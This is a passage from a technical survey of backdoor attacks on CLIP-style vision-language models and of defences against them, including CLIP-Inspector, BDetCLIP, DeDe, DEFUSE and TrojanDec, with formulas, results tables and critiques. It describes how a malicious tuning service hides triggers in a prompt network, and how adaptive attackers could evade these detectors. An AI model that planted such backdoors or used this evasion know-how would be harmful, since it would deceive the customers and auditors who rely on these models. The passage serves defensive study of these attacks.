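A company with little data or computing power can pay a service to adapt CLIP to its task. In prompt tuning, which CBPT also uses, the service trains only the vectors around each class name and leaves both encoders frozen. CoCoOp, a common version, uses a small network that reads the embedding of each image and produces suitable prompt vectors for it. The similarity between image x and class k is then

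$$
\ell_k(x)=\cos\big(I(x),T(h(x),k)\big)
$$

where h is the small network. The class descriptions therefore change from image to image, and whoever trains h controls how.

*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a malicious service can hide a backdoor in this network. A different attack, also called BadCLIP, alters the encoder itself. CleanerCLIP and InverTune were tested against that second attack, and *BadCLIP++* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

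Bai and colleagues needed only 16 images per class. Their trigger is faint noise across the whole picture, which changes the image embedding only slightly, but the small network turns this into a large shift in the class descriptions. The target's caption therefore moves towards the image as well, unlike in the backdoors described so far, where only the image moves.

Across eleven datasets, the average ASR was 99.52% for classes used in training and 99.02% for new ones. Accuracy on the training classes was 79.55%, compared with 80.47% for ordinary CoCoOp, so the customer would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. When Bai and colleagues used fixed prompts that ignored the image, ASR was still 95.31% on the training classes but only 2.21% on new ones. The backdoor therefore generalizes to new classes because of the network that adapts the prompts to each image.

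DECREE would not detect this backdoor, because the encoders are still OpenAI's originals. Triggered images of different classes also keep distinct embeddings instead of clustering. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor.

*SABRE-FL* (2025) deals with related risks in prompts that several parties train together, and *BAPLe++* (2026) with prompt-learning backdoors in medical models. Tuning the prompt in-house doesn't fully remove the risk. *BadBone* (2026) describes a supplied model whose backdoor is meant to stay inactive until the customer adds a learned visual prompt, so a scan before tuning could miss it.

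### CLIP-Inspector searches for one perturbation per class

*CLIP-Inspector* assumes that the customer passes the finished model to an independent auditor, who has the weights and a list of possible target classes. The auditor also needs about 1,000 unlabelled pictures that don't show any of those classes. These out-of-distribution images help because a clean model shouldn't put them all in the same class, whereas the backdoor can send almost any picture to its target class.

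For each class c, the scan looks for a single perturbation δ that makes the model choose c for as many of the pictures as possible. It minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_c(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}\ell_k(x+\delta)\right],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \tfrac{4}{255}
$$

D is the set of pictures, and the limit means that no pixel value may change by more than 4/255 of its range. The loss falls as class c's lead over the highest-scoring other class grows. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the scan doesn't penalise the size of the changed area, so it can reconstruct faint noise over the whole picture. One pass through the pictures, or about 32 steps per class, is enough. On models with Bai and colleagues' backdoor, the reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 60% with 100 pictures, 89% with 500 and 95% with 1,000.

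#### The anomaly score

Most small perturbations of a clean model work poorly for every class. In a backdoored model, the search for the target class should quickly reach a low loss and a high ASR. CLIP-Inspector expresses both as standard deviations from the average of all classes and subtracts one from the other:

$$
S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)
$$

It then standardises these scores in the same way and reports a backdoor if the highest is at least 2.

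The reliability of this rule depends on the number of classes. Among n values, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. With four classes that maximum is 1.73, so a customer with four or fewer could never get a positive result at the threshold of 2. With many classes, false positives can become common. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, at least one would exceed 2 about two thirds of the time.

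According to its supplement, *CLIP-Inspector* also treats a score as invalid if the reconstructed trigger works on fewer than half of the images, which probably prevents many of these false alarms. For the clean model trained on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, no perturbation had an ASR above about 34%.

#### Results on 50 models

The test used ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. The backdoors were Bai and colleagues' attack, Blended, WaNet and SIBA, which changes a small number of pixels very slightly. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two backdoored models and wrongly flagging one clean one. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse.

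With only ten clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. All three errors occurred on datasets whose classes are hard for CLIP to distinguish: aircraft models, textures and satellite images. The counts for individual classes also suggest that the scan identified the wrong target in one of the 38 detections, which involved a WaNet model for satellite images.

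Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on a data-centre graphics card, while Neural Cleanse took six hours. The scanned classes always included the true target. That is a reasonable assumption for a customer with a fixed set of classes, because the attacker wants one of them as the output, but it is less safe if the customer adds classes later. Doubling the number of classes could require about four times the computation, because each additional class needs its own perturbation and adds a competing class to every other search.

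CLIP-Inspector may also work on backdoors in the image encoder. Without changes, it detected all three backdoors that its developers planted by fine-tuning the encoder with Blended-style triggers. Unlike DECREE, it needed the class list.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but not to slightly altered copies, which makes the backdoor harder to reconstruct. According to the supplement, CLIP-Inspector detected eight of ten such models. The count would be seven under the rule that a reconstructed trigger must work on at least half of the images, because the trigger reconstructed for the texture dataset had an ASR of only 31.54%. This training also lowered the attack's average ASR from 99% to 64%, which is still useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

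#### Using the reconstructed trigger for repair

If the auditor also has a small set of labelled images from the customer's task, they can use the scan's result to repair the model. The auditor adds the reconstructed trigger to these images and briefly continues prompt tuning with the correct labels. Like CBPT, this teaches the text side to ignore a substitute for the real trigger while the encoders stay frozen.

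The supplement compares this repair with three variants of the procedure that instead use no trigger, random noise, or a trigger reconstructed for the wrong class. The table gives the average ASR (%) over ten datasets.

| Attack | Before repair | No trigger | Random noise | Wrong class | Suspected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 99.0 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| The adaptive version | 64.1 | 59.4 | 55.1 | 43.5 | 4.2 |
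| Blended | 99.7 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| WaNet | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 5.3 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Using the trigger reconstructed for the suspected class reduced the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%, while accuracy stayed at about 81%. It worked even for WaNet, which warps the image, although the reconstructed trigger only adds noise. Every option worked against SIBA, so the results for that attack provide little evidence of the reconstruction's value. For the other attacks, using a trigger for the wrong class left the ASR between 43.5% and 70.0%, so identifying the right target is as important here as it was for InverTune.

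## BDetCLIP, which tests each image with two sets of class descriptions

Repairs and scans usually need the encoder's weights, but BDetCLIP needs only its embeddings and checks each image as it arrives. It compares the image with two sets of texts about the possible classes, one accurate and one partly irrelevant, and flags the image if its similarity to the texts changes too little between the two sets. Niu, He and colleagues introduced it in *BDetCLIP* (2024) as the first method for detecting triggered images while CLIP is in use. The final version appeared at ICML in 2025 as *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*.

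### Accurate and irrelevant descriptions

For each class, the defender prepares two kinds of text. The accurate descriptions are several sentences about what the class looks like. For "goldfish", they mention the orange or gold colour, forked tail and shiny scales. The irrelevant text names the class and then describes something unrelated, such as "A photo of a goldfish" followed by "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street."

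Niu and colleagues found that when one set of class texts replaces the other, the similarities between the texts and a clean image change considerably, and more than they do for a triggered image. They attribute this to triggers usually being simple, meaningless pixel patterns. Poisoned training ties such a pattern to the target's caption, but not to the colours, shapes and parts that a detailed description mentions. Niu and colleagues call the use of two opposed sets of texts contrastive prompting.

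A language model, GPT-4 in most of the experiments, writes both sets. For one set, it is told to list attributes that help to identify a class. That prompt includes a sample answer for goldfish and rules out empty statements, such as that goldfish are alive. For the other set, the model is told to write a random sentence of at most ten words that has nothing to do with the class.

The defender has a language model write these texts once for each class list, before any images arrive. For the 101 dishes in Food-101, a set of food photographs, this took about 17 minutes and cost $2.50 with GPT-4, compared with 7 minutes and $0.48 with GPT-4o. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, took longer but wrote texts that worked about as well, so a defender doesn't need a commercial language model.

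### The score and the threshold

Let D_j be the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class j, and R_j the embedding of its irrelevant text. BDetCLIP gives an image x the score

$$
\Omega(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left[\cos(I(x),D_j)-\cos(I(x),R_j)\right]
$$

where C is the number of classes. The sum covers every class because the defender doesn't know the image's true label. BDetCLIP flags the image if Ω(x) is below a threshold ε.

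Suppose a system has three classes, and a photograph of a dog arrives both without and with the trigger for "banana". These similarities are invented:

| Class | Clean: accurate | Clean: irrelevant | Difference | Triggered: accurate | Triggered: irrelevant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Cat | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
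| Banana | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | | 0.20 | | | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.10, BDetCLIP accepts the clean photograph and flags the triggered one. It doesn't use CLIP's label for the triggered image, "banana".

To set the threshold, Niu and colleagues take a small set V of clean images and use the lowest score among them:

$$
\epsilon=\min_{x\in V}\Omega(x)
$$

The expected false alarm rate depends on the size of V. If V contains n images of the same kind as those the system will receive, a new clean image is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. It causes a false alarm if its score is the lowest, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). A defender therefore needs 99 clean images for an expected rate of 1%, and 9,999 for 0.01%. But adding images can lower the threshold and never raise it, which may let more triggered images through.

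The rule also depends on V being completely clean. If V contains even one triggered image, the threshold can be no higher than that image's score, and on average at least half of all triggered images will pass. Niu and colleagues call their rule relatively simple and suggest that other rules could work better. For example, a low percentile of the scores in V would be less sensitive to a single bad image than the minimum.

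### The score reduces to one fixed vector

The formula appears to require two comparisons for every class, but it can be simplified. The following derivation uses only the definition of the score. CLIP's embeddings have length one. An average of several embeddings is usually shorter, so let d_j be D_j scaled back to length one. Each cosine similarity is then an inner product, and the image's embedding can be taken outside the sum:

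$$
\Omega(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left[\langle I(x),d_j\rangle-\langle I(x),R_j\rangle\right]=\langle I(x),w\rangle,\qquad w=\sum_{j=1}^{C}(d_j-R_j)
$$

The vector w depends only on the texts, so the defender can compute it in advance. Checking an image then takes one inner product, regardless of the number of classes. Zero-shot classification already requires the image's embedding, so the check adds almost no computation.

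The derivation also shows that the detector's boundary is a flat surface (a hyperplane), made up of the embeddings for which ⟨I(x), w⟩ = ε. BDetCLIP flags every image whose embedding falls on one side of it. The boundary is the same for every image, whatever label CLIP gives it.

The method's success therefore depends on where the triggered images lie. Ordinary poisoning clusters them together, so their scores are similar. BDetCLIP works if those scores are lower than those of nearly all clean images. The texts give some reason to expect this but don't guarantee it, and the cluster's position changes with the target. This may be why the AUROC for a patch trigger is 0.990 with the target "ant" but 0.930 with "banana".

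Another result complicates the explanation that triggered images are insensitive to wording. Niu and colleagues used the two sets of texts to classify images. With "ant" as the target and a label-consistent patch attack, the attack success rate was 97.1% with ordinary captions, 75.2% with the accurate descriptions and 11.6% with the irrelevant texts. The wording therefore strongly affected how triggered images were labelled. BDetCLIP's score hardly reflects this, because the target is only one of 1,000 classes in the sum. The score is closer to a measure of how much an image resembles descriptions of objects in general, compared with the irrelevant texts.

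The irrelevant texts cannot replace repairing the encoder, because they lowered clean accuracy from 53.9% to 30.9% in that test and left an attack success rate of 94.8% in another.

A later text-based check does depend on the predicted label. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (2026) paraphrases the caption CLIP chose and measures whether the image is also close to the paraphrases. A clean image usually is, while a triggered one tends to match the target caption but not its paraphrases.

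### Three detectors that alter the image

Niu and colleagues compared BDetCLIP with three detectors from research on classifiers. All of them alter the image and check how its label responds.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is the oldest of the three. It blends the image with other pictures and classifies each mixture. A clean image's label should change with the picture added to it, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target label. In one example, the model classified a handwritten 8 with a small square in the corner as a 7, whichever digit was blended with it. STRIP measures the randomness of the predictions as entropy and flags images with low entropy.

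*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens an image by multiplying all its pixel values by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, limiting the results to the valid range. The score is the fraction of these copies that keep the original label, so four out of five gives 0.8. Triggered images tend to keep their label, but so do clean images of some classes, which causes false alarms. A few clean examples of each class can partly correct for this.

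*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which applies common kinds of damage to an image, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, and compares how well the label withstands each one. A label that withstands some kinds much better than others suggests that the image contains a trigger.

SCALE-UP, TeCo and STRIP need less access to the model than BDetCLIP. The first two use only the predicted label and STRIP uses class probabilities, while BDetCLIP needs image and text embeddings. But all three have to process several altered copies of every image, and they ignore the text encoder.

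### Detection results

For the main test, Niu and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of which had a trigger. They tested detection on 50,000 ImageNet images, 15,000 of which had the trigger. The table gives AUROC, and LC marks the label-consistent version of an attack.

| Target | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
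| Ant | BadNet | 0.597 | 0.740 | 0.934 | 0.990 |
| Ant | Blended | 0.215 | 0.670 | 0.974 | 0.943 |
| Ant | BadNet-LC | 0.656 | 0.715 | 0.889 | 0.979 |
| Ant | Blended-LC | 0.216 | 0.737 | 0.981 | 0.942 |
| Banana | BadNet | 0.772 | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.930 |
| Banana | Blended | 0.111 | 0.692 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| Banana | BadNet-LC | 0.803 | 0.690 | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Banana | Blended-LC | 0.150 | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
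| Basketball | BadNet | 0.527 | 0.741 | 0.818 | 0.984 |
| Basketball | Blended | 0.273 | 0.715 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| Basketball | BadNet-LC | 0.684 | 0.755 | 0.904 | 0.992 |
| Basketball | Blended-LC | 0.265 | 0.650 | 0.873 | 0.993 |

BDetCLIP had the highest AUROC in nine of the twelve cases, and its AUROC never fell below 0.93. TeCo did better in the other three, which all used Blended triggers. BDetCLIP's advantage in accuracy is therefore clearest for patch triggers.

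STRIP's results for Blended triggers are far below 0.5, which means it ranked triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. Blending in another picture probably weakens the faint trigger pattern enough to change the label. Reversing STRIP's score would turn the 0.111 for "banana" into 0.889, but the original direction works better for patch triggers, and the defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect.

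Niu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other encoders and class lists. They also tested ISSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs for each image. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the triggers in each test.

| Test | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 CLIP, target "ant" | 0.295 | 0.761 | 0.845 | 0.942 |
| CLIP trained from scratch on CC3M, "banana" | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.930 |
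| Food-101, "baklava" | 0.569 | 0.720 | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| Caltech101, "dalmatian" | 0.770 | 0.609 | 0.775 | 0.983 |
| ISSBA, "banana" | 0.351 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.927 |

BDetCLIP's results varied little across tests, while the other methods' results varied widely. The ISSBA result is useful because triggers that differ from image to image can defeat a scan for one fixed pattern, as DSBA's did with DECREE. BDetCLIP does not depend on what the trigger looks like, only on where the image's embedding lies. It performed much worse against BadCLIP, the attack designed for CLIP's encoders, with an AUROC of 0.694.

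The other attack named BadCLIP hides the backdoor in a prompt network. Niu and colleagues added the learned prompt to the irrelevant texts and reached an AUROC of 0.977. In the same test, STRIP reached 0.987 and SCALE-UP 0.976, so this result shows little advantage from using the text, although Niu and colleagues present it as further evidence of the method's strength.

#### Running time

The times for all 50,000 images differ far more than the AUROC figures:

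| Method | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | 3 min 8 s | 4 ms |
| SCALE-UP | 9 min 7 s | 11 ms |
| STRIP | 253 min 43 s | 304 ms |
| TeCo | 637 min 34 s | 765 ms |

TeCo took about 200 times as long as BDetCLIP. BDetCLIP embeds each image only once, while STRIP classified 64 mixtures for every image and TeCo applied twelve kinds of damage at several strengths. At three quarters of a second per image, TeCo could be too slow for a service that labels images as users upload them, even where it detects a Blended trigger slightly better than BDetCLIP.

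### How the wording changes the results

Longer irrelevant sentences make BDetCLIP worse, sometimes dramatically. The table shows AUROC with "ant" as the target.

| Length of the irrelevant sentence | BadNet | Blended | BadNet-LC | Blended-LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 words | 0.987 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.959 |
| Up to 20 words | 0.981 | 0.777 | 0.952 | 0.920 |
| Up to 30 words | 0.980 | 0.644 | 0.955 | 0.868 |

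With 30 words, the check still works for patches but is not much better than guessing for Blended. The Blended AUROC in the first row is already below the 0.943 in the main comparison. It matches the result Niu and colleagues got with one accurate description per class, which suggests that they used only one here. With five descriptions, the AUROC for Blended was 0.928.

The BDetCLIP paper attributes the decline to long irrelevant sentences, whose text outweighs the class name. The similarities of triggered images then change too, and their scores move closer to those of clean images. In the derivation, different sentences change the direction of w, which tilts the boundary. A Blended trigger seems to place its images where a small tilt has more effect.

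Another test replaced each set of texts in turn with ordinary captions such as "a photo of an ant". Replacing the accurate descriptions lowered average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.928, while replacing the irrelevant sentences lowered it to 0.862. For the label-consistent Blended attack, replacing the irrelevant sentences lowered AUROC from 0.942 to 0.684. The short irrelevant sentences therefore contribute more to detection than the detailed descriptions, even though writing the descriptions takes most of the time and money.

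This sensitivity is a practical problem because a defender can't see it. If the defender asks a language model for slightly longer sentences, the detector still accepts clean images as before. Its weakness would show only in a test with real triggers, so checking the wording requires planting a few backdoors in spare copies of an encoder.

### What a high AUROC means when triggers are rare

In the main test, 30% of the images had a trigger. Niu and colleagues also tried 50% and 70%, found almost the same AUROC, and concluded that the method is robust to the proportion of triggered images. But AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, so it can't show how the proportion affects the number of false alarms per correct detection.

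Suppose again that one image in 10,000 has a trigger, and that a detector catches 90% of triggered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Out of a million images, it flags 90 of the 100 triggered ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so about one flagged image in 557 has a trigger. If the same detector were run on the mixture of triggered and clean images that Niu and colleagues used, nearly nine in ten flagged images would have one.

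A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. How quickly depends on the shape of the score distributions. If clean and triggered scores both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with the rates above has an AUROC of about 0.98, near the top of BDetCLIP's range. The same detector would then offer these choices:

| Clean images flagged | Triggered images flagged | Alarms that are real |
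|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1 in 557 |
| 1% | 73% | 1 in 139 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 1 in 24 |
| 0.01% | 21% | 1 in 6 |

An AUROC of 0.946, BDetCLIP's average for "banana", would mean catching a little under three quarters of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 5%. This detection rate is calculated from the AUROC, not measured, and the real rate could be higher or lower depending on the extremes of BDetCLIP's score distributions.

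Gao and colleagues reported STRIP's results in a form more useful for this purpose. They set the threshold to reject 1% of clean images and measured how many triggered ones got through, which was fewer than 1% overall on three small image sets. Niu and colleagues report only AUROC and running time, so we don't know the detection rate at the threshold they recommend. Other detectors also perform poorly when triggers are rare. *DEFUSE* reports that almost all the defences it compared failed when only 1% of the data had a trigger.

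Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that BDetCLIP identifies suspicious images but doesn't locate or remove the trigger, so the system must refuse the image, send it to a person or run another check. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a photo service with a million uploads a day would wrongly flag about 50,000 images daily. BDetCLIP could be a fast first check, with a slower method such as TeCo examining only the images it flags. This would remove many false alarms if the two methods tend to make different mistakes, but the system would accept any triggered image that either method missed.

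### What the defender needs and what an attacker could change

BDetCLIP needs embeddings from both encoders, so it can't protect a service that returns only labels. It also needs a class list and a small set of clean images for setting the threshold. The class list makes it harder to apply directly to image search, where users can type any phrase. Because w is an average over many descriptions, a broad general list might work there, but the experiments only used class lists that included the attacker's target.

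The clean test images also belonged to the listed classes. Real users upload screenshots, documents and blurred photographs, which may match none of the descriptions well. Such images could have low scores without any trigger, so the defender should set the threshold using images from the system's real traffic. The defender has to recompute both w and the threshold whenever the class list changes.

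Niu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could evade it, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. The derivation shows that such an attack would challenge the assumption that triggered images fall on the suspicious side of BDetCLIP's flat decision boundary. Zero-shot classification labels an image by its nearest caption, and an embedding nearest to the target caption need not lie on that side. Someone who trains and republishes an encoder has considerable control over where triggered images are embedded, so the high AUROC against standard attacks is little evidence that BDetCLIP would detect an adaptive one.

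Keeping the texts secret would help only somewhat. With 1,000 classes, w averages thousands of sentences, so an attacker who asks a language model to describe the same classes may get a similar vector. A defender could instead score each image with several sets of texts written in different styles. Each extra set adds only one inner product per image, but also another threshold and more chances of a false alarm.

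## DEFUSE, DeDe and region checks, which test images without class descriptions

BDetCLIP needs a list of classes and two sets of texts about them. A defender without such a list can still check whether an image matches its embedding. For example, a picture of a dog should not have the embedding of a banana. DeDe and DEFUSE test for a match by generating a new picture from the embedding. Region checks cover up parts of the picture and measure how far the embedding moves.

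### DeDe rebuilds the picture from its embedding

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, trained a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures. An embedding doesn't contain enough detail to fix every pixel, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original, which supply colour and texture. The suspect encoder stays frozen while the decoder learns to reduce the reconstruction error:

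$$
\ell(x)=\lVert x-h(I(x),\,m\odot x)\rVert^2
$$

Here h is the decoder and m is a mask that leaves only the chosen patches visible. Training usually hides 90% of the image and testing hides 99%, which makes the reconstruction depend more on the embedding. DeDe flags an image if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average training error.

If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder has to reconstruct the image from an aeroplane's embedding and a few patches of fur. Hou and colleagues expected this to produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or a meaningless image. In their published examples, however, the reconstructions for DRUPE, an attack that hides triggered images among normal ones in the embedding space, contained the trigger pattern, while those for CLIP had blocks of missing detail. Both flaws raised the reconstruction error enough for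 detection.

The defender needs only embeddings and unlabelled images, which can come from another dataset. In the main test, half of the 10,000 images had a trigger. The last column gives AUROC for a decoder trained on STL-10 instead of the dataset used to plant the backdoor. BadCLIP here refers to the attack on CLIP's encoders.

| Attack | Encoder | Detected | False alarms | AUROC | AUROC, STL-10 |
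|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18, images only | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | ResNet-18, images only | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18, images only | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Carlini and Terzis | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.925 | 0.798 |

In every row, the share of triggered pictures missed almost exactly equals the false alarm rate. A threshold of 1.5 times the training error would produce this only by coincidence. The threshold seems to have come from the test set, for example by flagging exactly half of the pictures, which a defender couldn't do. The AUROC figures don't have this problem. When only 1% of the pictures had a trigger, DeDe detected 84% of BadCLIP's but also flagged 19.4% of clean ones, so about one alarm in 24 was real.

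Training the decoder on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and each new encoder needs its own decoder. Hou and colleagues do not report the time per image and did not test an attack aimed at DeDe.

#### Later tests of DeDe

*BackdoorIDS* (2026), which presents another input check, found that DeDe detected 89.01% of BadEncoder's triggered images, close to the original result. DeDe did much worse in tests on CLIP. In *DEFUSE*, it caught 85.3% of triggered images from Carlini and Terzis's attack, but only 55.4% of the images it flagged had a trigger. If half the test images were triggered, as the chance-level scores suggest, DeDe also flagged about 69% of the clean images.

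The DEFUSE paper attributes the gap to image size, because its images were 224 × 224 pixels and it gives the size in DeDe's original experiments as 64 × 64. But Hou and colleagues list 224 × 224 for their CLIP experiments. Their published CLIP examples were smaller images enlarged to that size, which may explain part of the gap, since enlarged images have little fine detail for a decoder to get wrong.

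Another weakness is that DeDe's decoder can rely on the visible patches and neglect the embedding. On 32 × 32 pixel road-sign images, a trigger 4 pixels wide had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%, but DeDe's AUROC fell to 82.4%. The reconstructions closely resembled the originals.

DeDe did worst against the delayed backdoor of Jin and colleagues, which becomes active when a customer fine-tunes the encoder. With CLIP, DeDe accepted only 11.08% of clean pictures, and the ASR among the pictures it accepted was still 65.95%. With a ResNet-50 trained on images alone, it accepted 21.19% of clean pictures, and the ASR among accepted pictures was 95.56%.

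### DEFUSE compares meaning instead of pixels

DEFUSE replaces the small decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that generates pictures from text by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The defender adapts this generator to take the suspect encoder's embeddings in place of text. A new linear layer, W, converts each embedding into four vectors of the kind the generator normally gets from a prompt. Training adds noise ε to a picture and teaches the generator to predict that noise:

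$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,I(x)W)\rVert^2
$$

The noisy picture at step t is x_t, and ε_θ is the generator's prediction. Training changes only W and parts of the layers that process the prompt, so the generator keeps most of what it has learned about natural pictures. The experiments used one pass through pictures from 900 ImageNet classes.

When a picture arrives, the adapted generator produces a new one, x̂, from its embedding. DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without text, then embeds both pictures, and their cosine similarity is the score:

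$$
s(x)=\cos(\phi(x),\phi(\hat x))
$$

Here φ is DINOv2. A clean photograph of a dog should produce another dog, perhaps of a different breed or in a different pose. One containing the trigger should produce a banana or something meaningless. DEFUSE flags images that score below a threshold, 0.1 by default. The defender doesn't need the suspect encoder's weights, but has to trust the generator and DINOv2.

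#### The Bayesian argument

*DEFUSE* derives this procedure from Bayes' rule. Let z be the embedding of picture x, and let B mean that the picture has a trigger. Then

$$
P(B\mid x,z)\propto P(x\mid B,z)\,P(B\mid z)
$$

The derivation treats the last factor as constant. The defender has no triggered pictures to learn P(x | B, z) from, so DEFUSE estimates how probable the picture would be if it were clean. A picture is suspect if a generator trained on clean pictures would rarely produce it from its embedding.

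The gap in this argument is easier to see in the odds, where C means that the picture is clean:

$$
\frac{P(B\mid x,z)}{P(C\mid x,z)}=\frac{P(x\mid B,z)}{P(x\mid C,z)}\cdot\frac{P(B\mid z)}{P(C\mid z)}
$$

DEFUSE estimates only P(x | C, z). This can also be small for an unusual clean picture, which may be just as improbable among triggered pictures. If so, it shouldn't raise the odds. The last fraction also varies, because triggered images often cluster together, so the embedding alone can be evidence of a trigger. Since DEFUSE ignores that evidence, it can still work when an attacker avoids clustering.

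The generator also can't estimate the probability of an exact picture, because the embedding discards too much detail. DEFUSE therefore uses similarity of meaning instead. The case for this substitution is experimental. For Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP, the AUROC was 0.735 with pixel distance and 0.997 with DINOv2.

The choice of measure also determines which clean pictures are at risk of false alarms. Among 150,000 pictures from CC3M, those with one clear object tended to score better than crowded scenes and pictures containing text or symbols. A service that receives many screenshots or posters could therefore have more false alarms than tests on ImageNet photographs indicate.

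#### Results on CLIP and image-only encoders

Three of the seven attacks in the main test used CLIP. The table reports AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. If half the images have a trigger, random guessing scores about 0.5. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall under the same assumption.

| Attack | Encoder | DEFUSE detected | DEFUSE false alarms | DEFUSE AUPRC | DeDe AUPRC |
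|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.0% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 92.2% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 23% | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18, images only | 93.4% | 17% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18, images only | 80.2% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| BLTO | ResNet-18, images only | 86.8% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| SSLBackdoor | ResNet-18, images only | 85.2% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

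DEFUSE's results are more consistent than DeDe's, but its false alarm rates of 8% to 23% are too high for a service where triggers are rare. Against the simplest CLIP attack, an existing check based on embedding density also scored 0.96 without generating any images, but its score fell to 0.69 against BadCLIP.

In a harder test, DEFUSE filtered data in which only 1% of the pictures had a trigger, and could remove up to 10% of the pictures. It removed 73.4% of BadCLIP's triggered pictures, but the ASR only fell from 88.9% to 73.1%. A classifier trained with the help of 10,000 clean pictures raised detection to 99.9% and brought the ASR to zero. But this loses one of the method's advantages, which is that it needs little clean data from the system's own task.

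The generator can also replace a suspicious picture instead of rejecting it. This reduced the ASR of Carlini and Terzis's attack from 95.2% to 8.0%, but accuracy rose only from zero to 22.0%. Most of the replaced pictures were therefore no longer given the target label but were still misclassified.

#### Cost and adaptive tests

*DEFUSE* does not report a time per image. It reaches its best detection with twenty generator steps, which take far more computation than BDetCLIP's single inner product. The delay matters less if the system is already slow. In one test, the *BackdoorIDS* check adds 3.2 seconds to the model's own 9.9, an increase of about a third.

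In one adaptive test, the attacker changed each picture slightly so that its reconstruction would match it more closely. AUROC fell to 0.78, but adding random noise to the pictures, which the attacker had not accounted for, restored it to 0.90. In another test, adding up to 30,000 triggered pictures (about 3.3% of the total) to the generator's training data had little effect. Neither test involved training the encoder itself to evade DEFUSE, which an attacker who publishes a checkpoint could do.

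### Region checks compare parts with the whole

If a small patch controls the embedding, covering that patch should change the embedding sharply. *TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) slides a square of random pixels across the picture and measures how similar each covered version's embedding is to the original's. In the paper's example of a triggered picture, most similarities were below 0.7 when the square covered at least a quarter of the trigger and above 0.9 otherwise. A statistical test decides whether the similarities form one group or two, and two groups indicate a trigger. The method requires no captions, model weights or clean pictures.

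On backdoored CLIP encoders, TrojanDec flagged 0.94% to 1.65% of clean pictures and missed 0.02% to 1.16% of triggered ones. These tests used classifiers built on the image encoder, not zero-shot labels. The settings imply about 64 partly covered copies per picture, each of which needs its own embedding. In adaptive tests on small image-only encoders, the method still worked when the trigger was slightly larger than the covering square or appeared at random positions. It missed at most 3.12% of triggered pictures when positions were random. Liu and colleagues assume a patch trigger and leave other trigger types to future work.

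#### CLIPGuard removes the suspicious region

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed CLIPGuard for what they call "embedding-space backdoors", a term that covers all the standard attacks on CLIP's image encoder.

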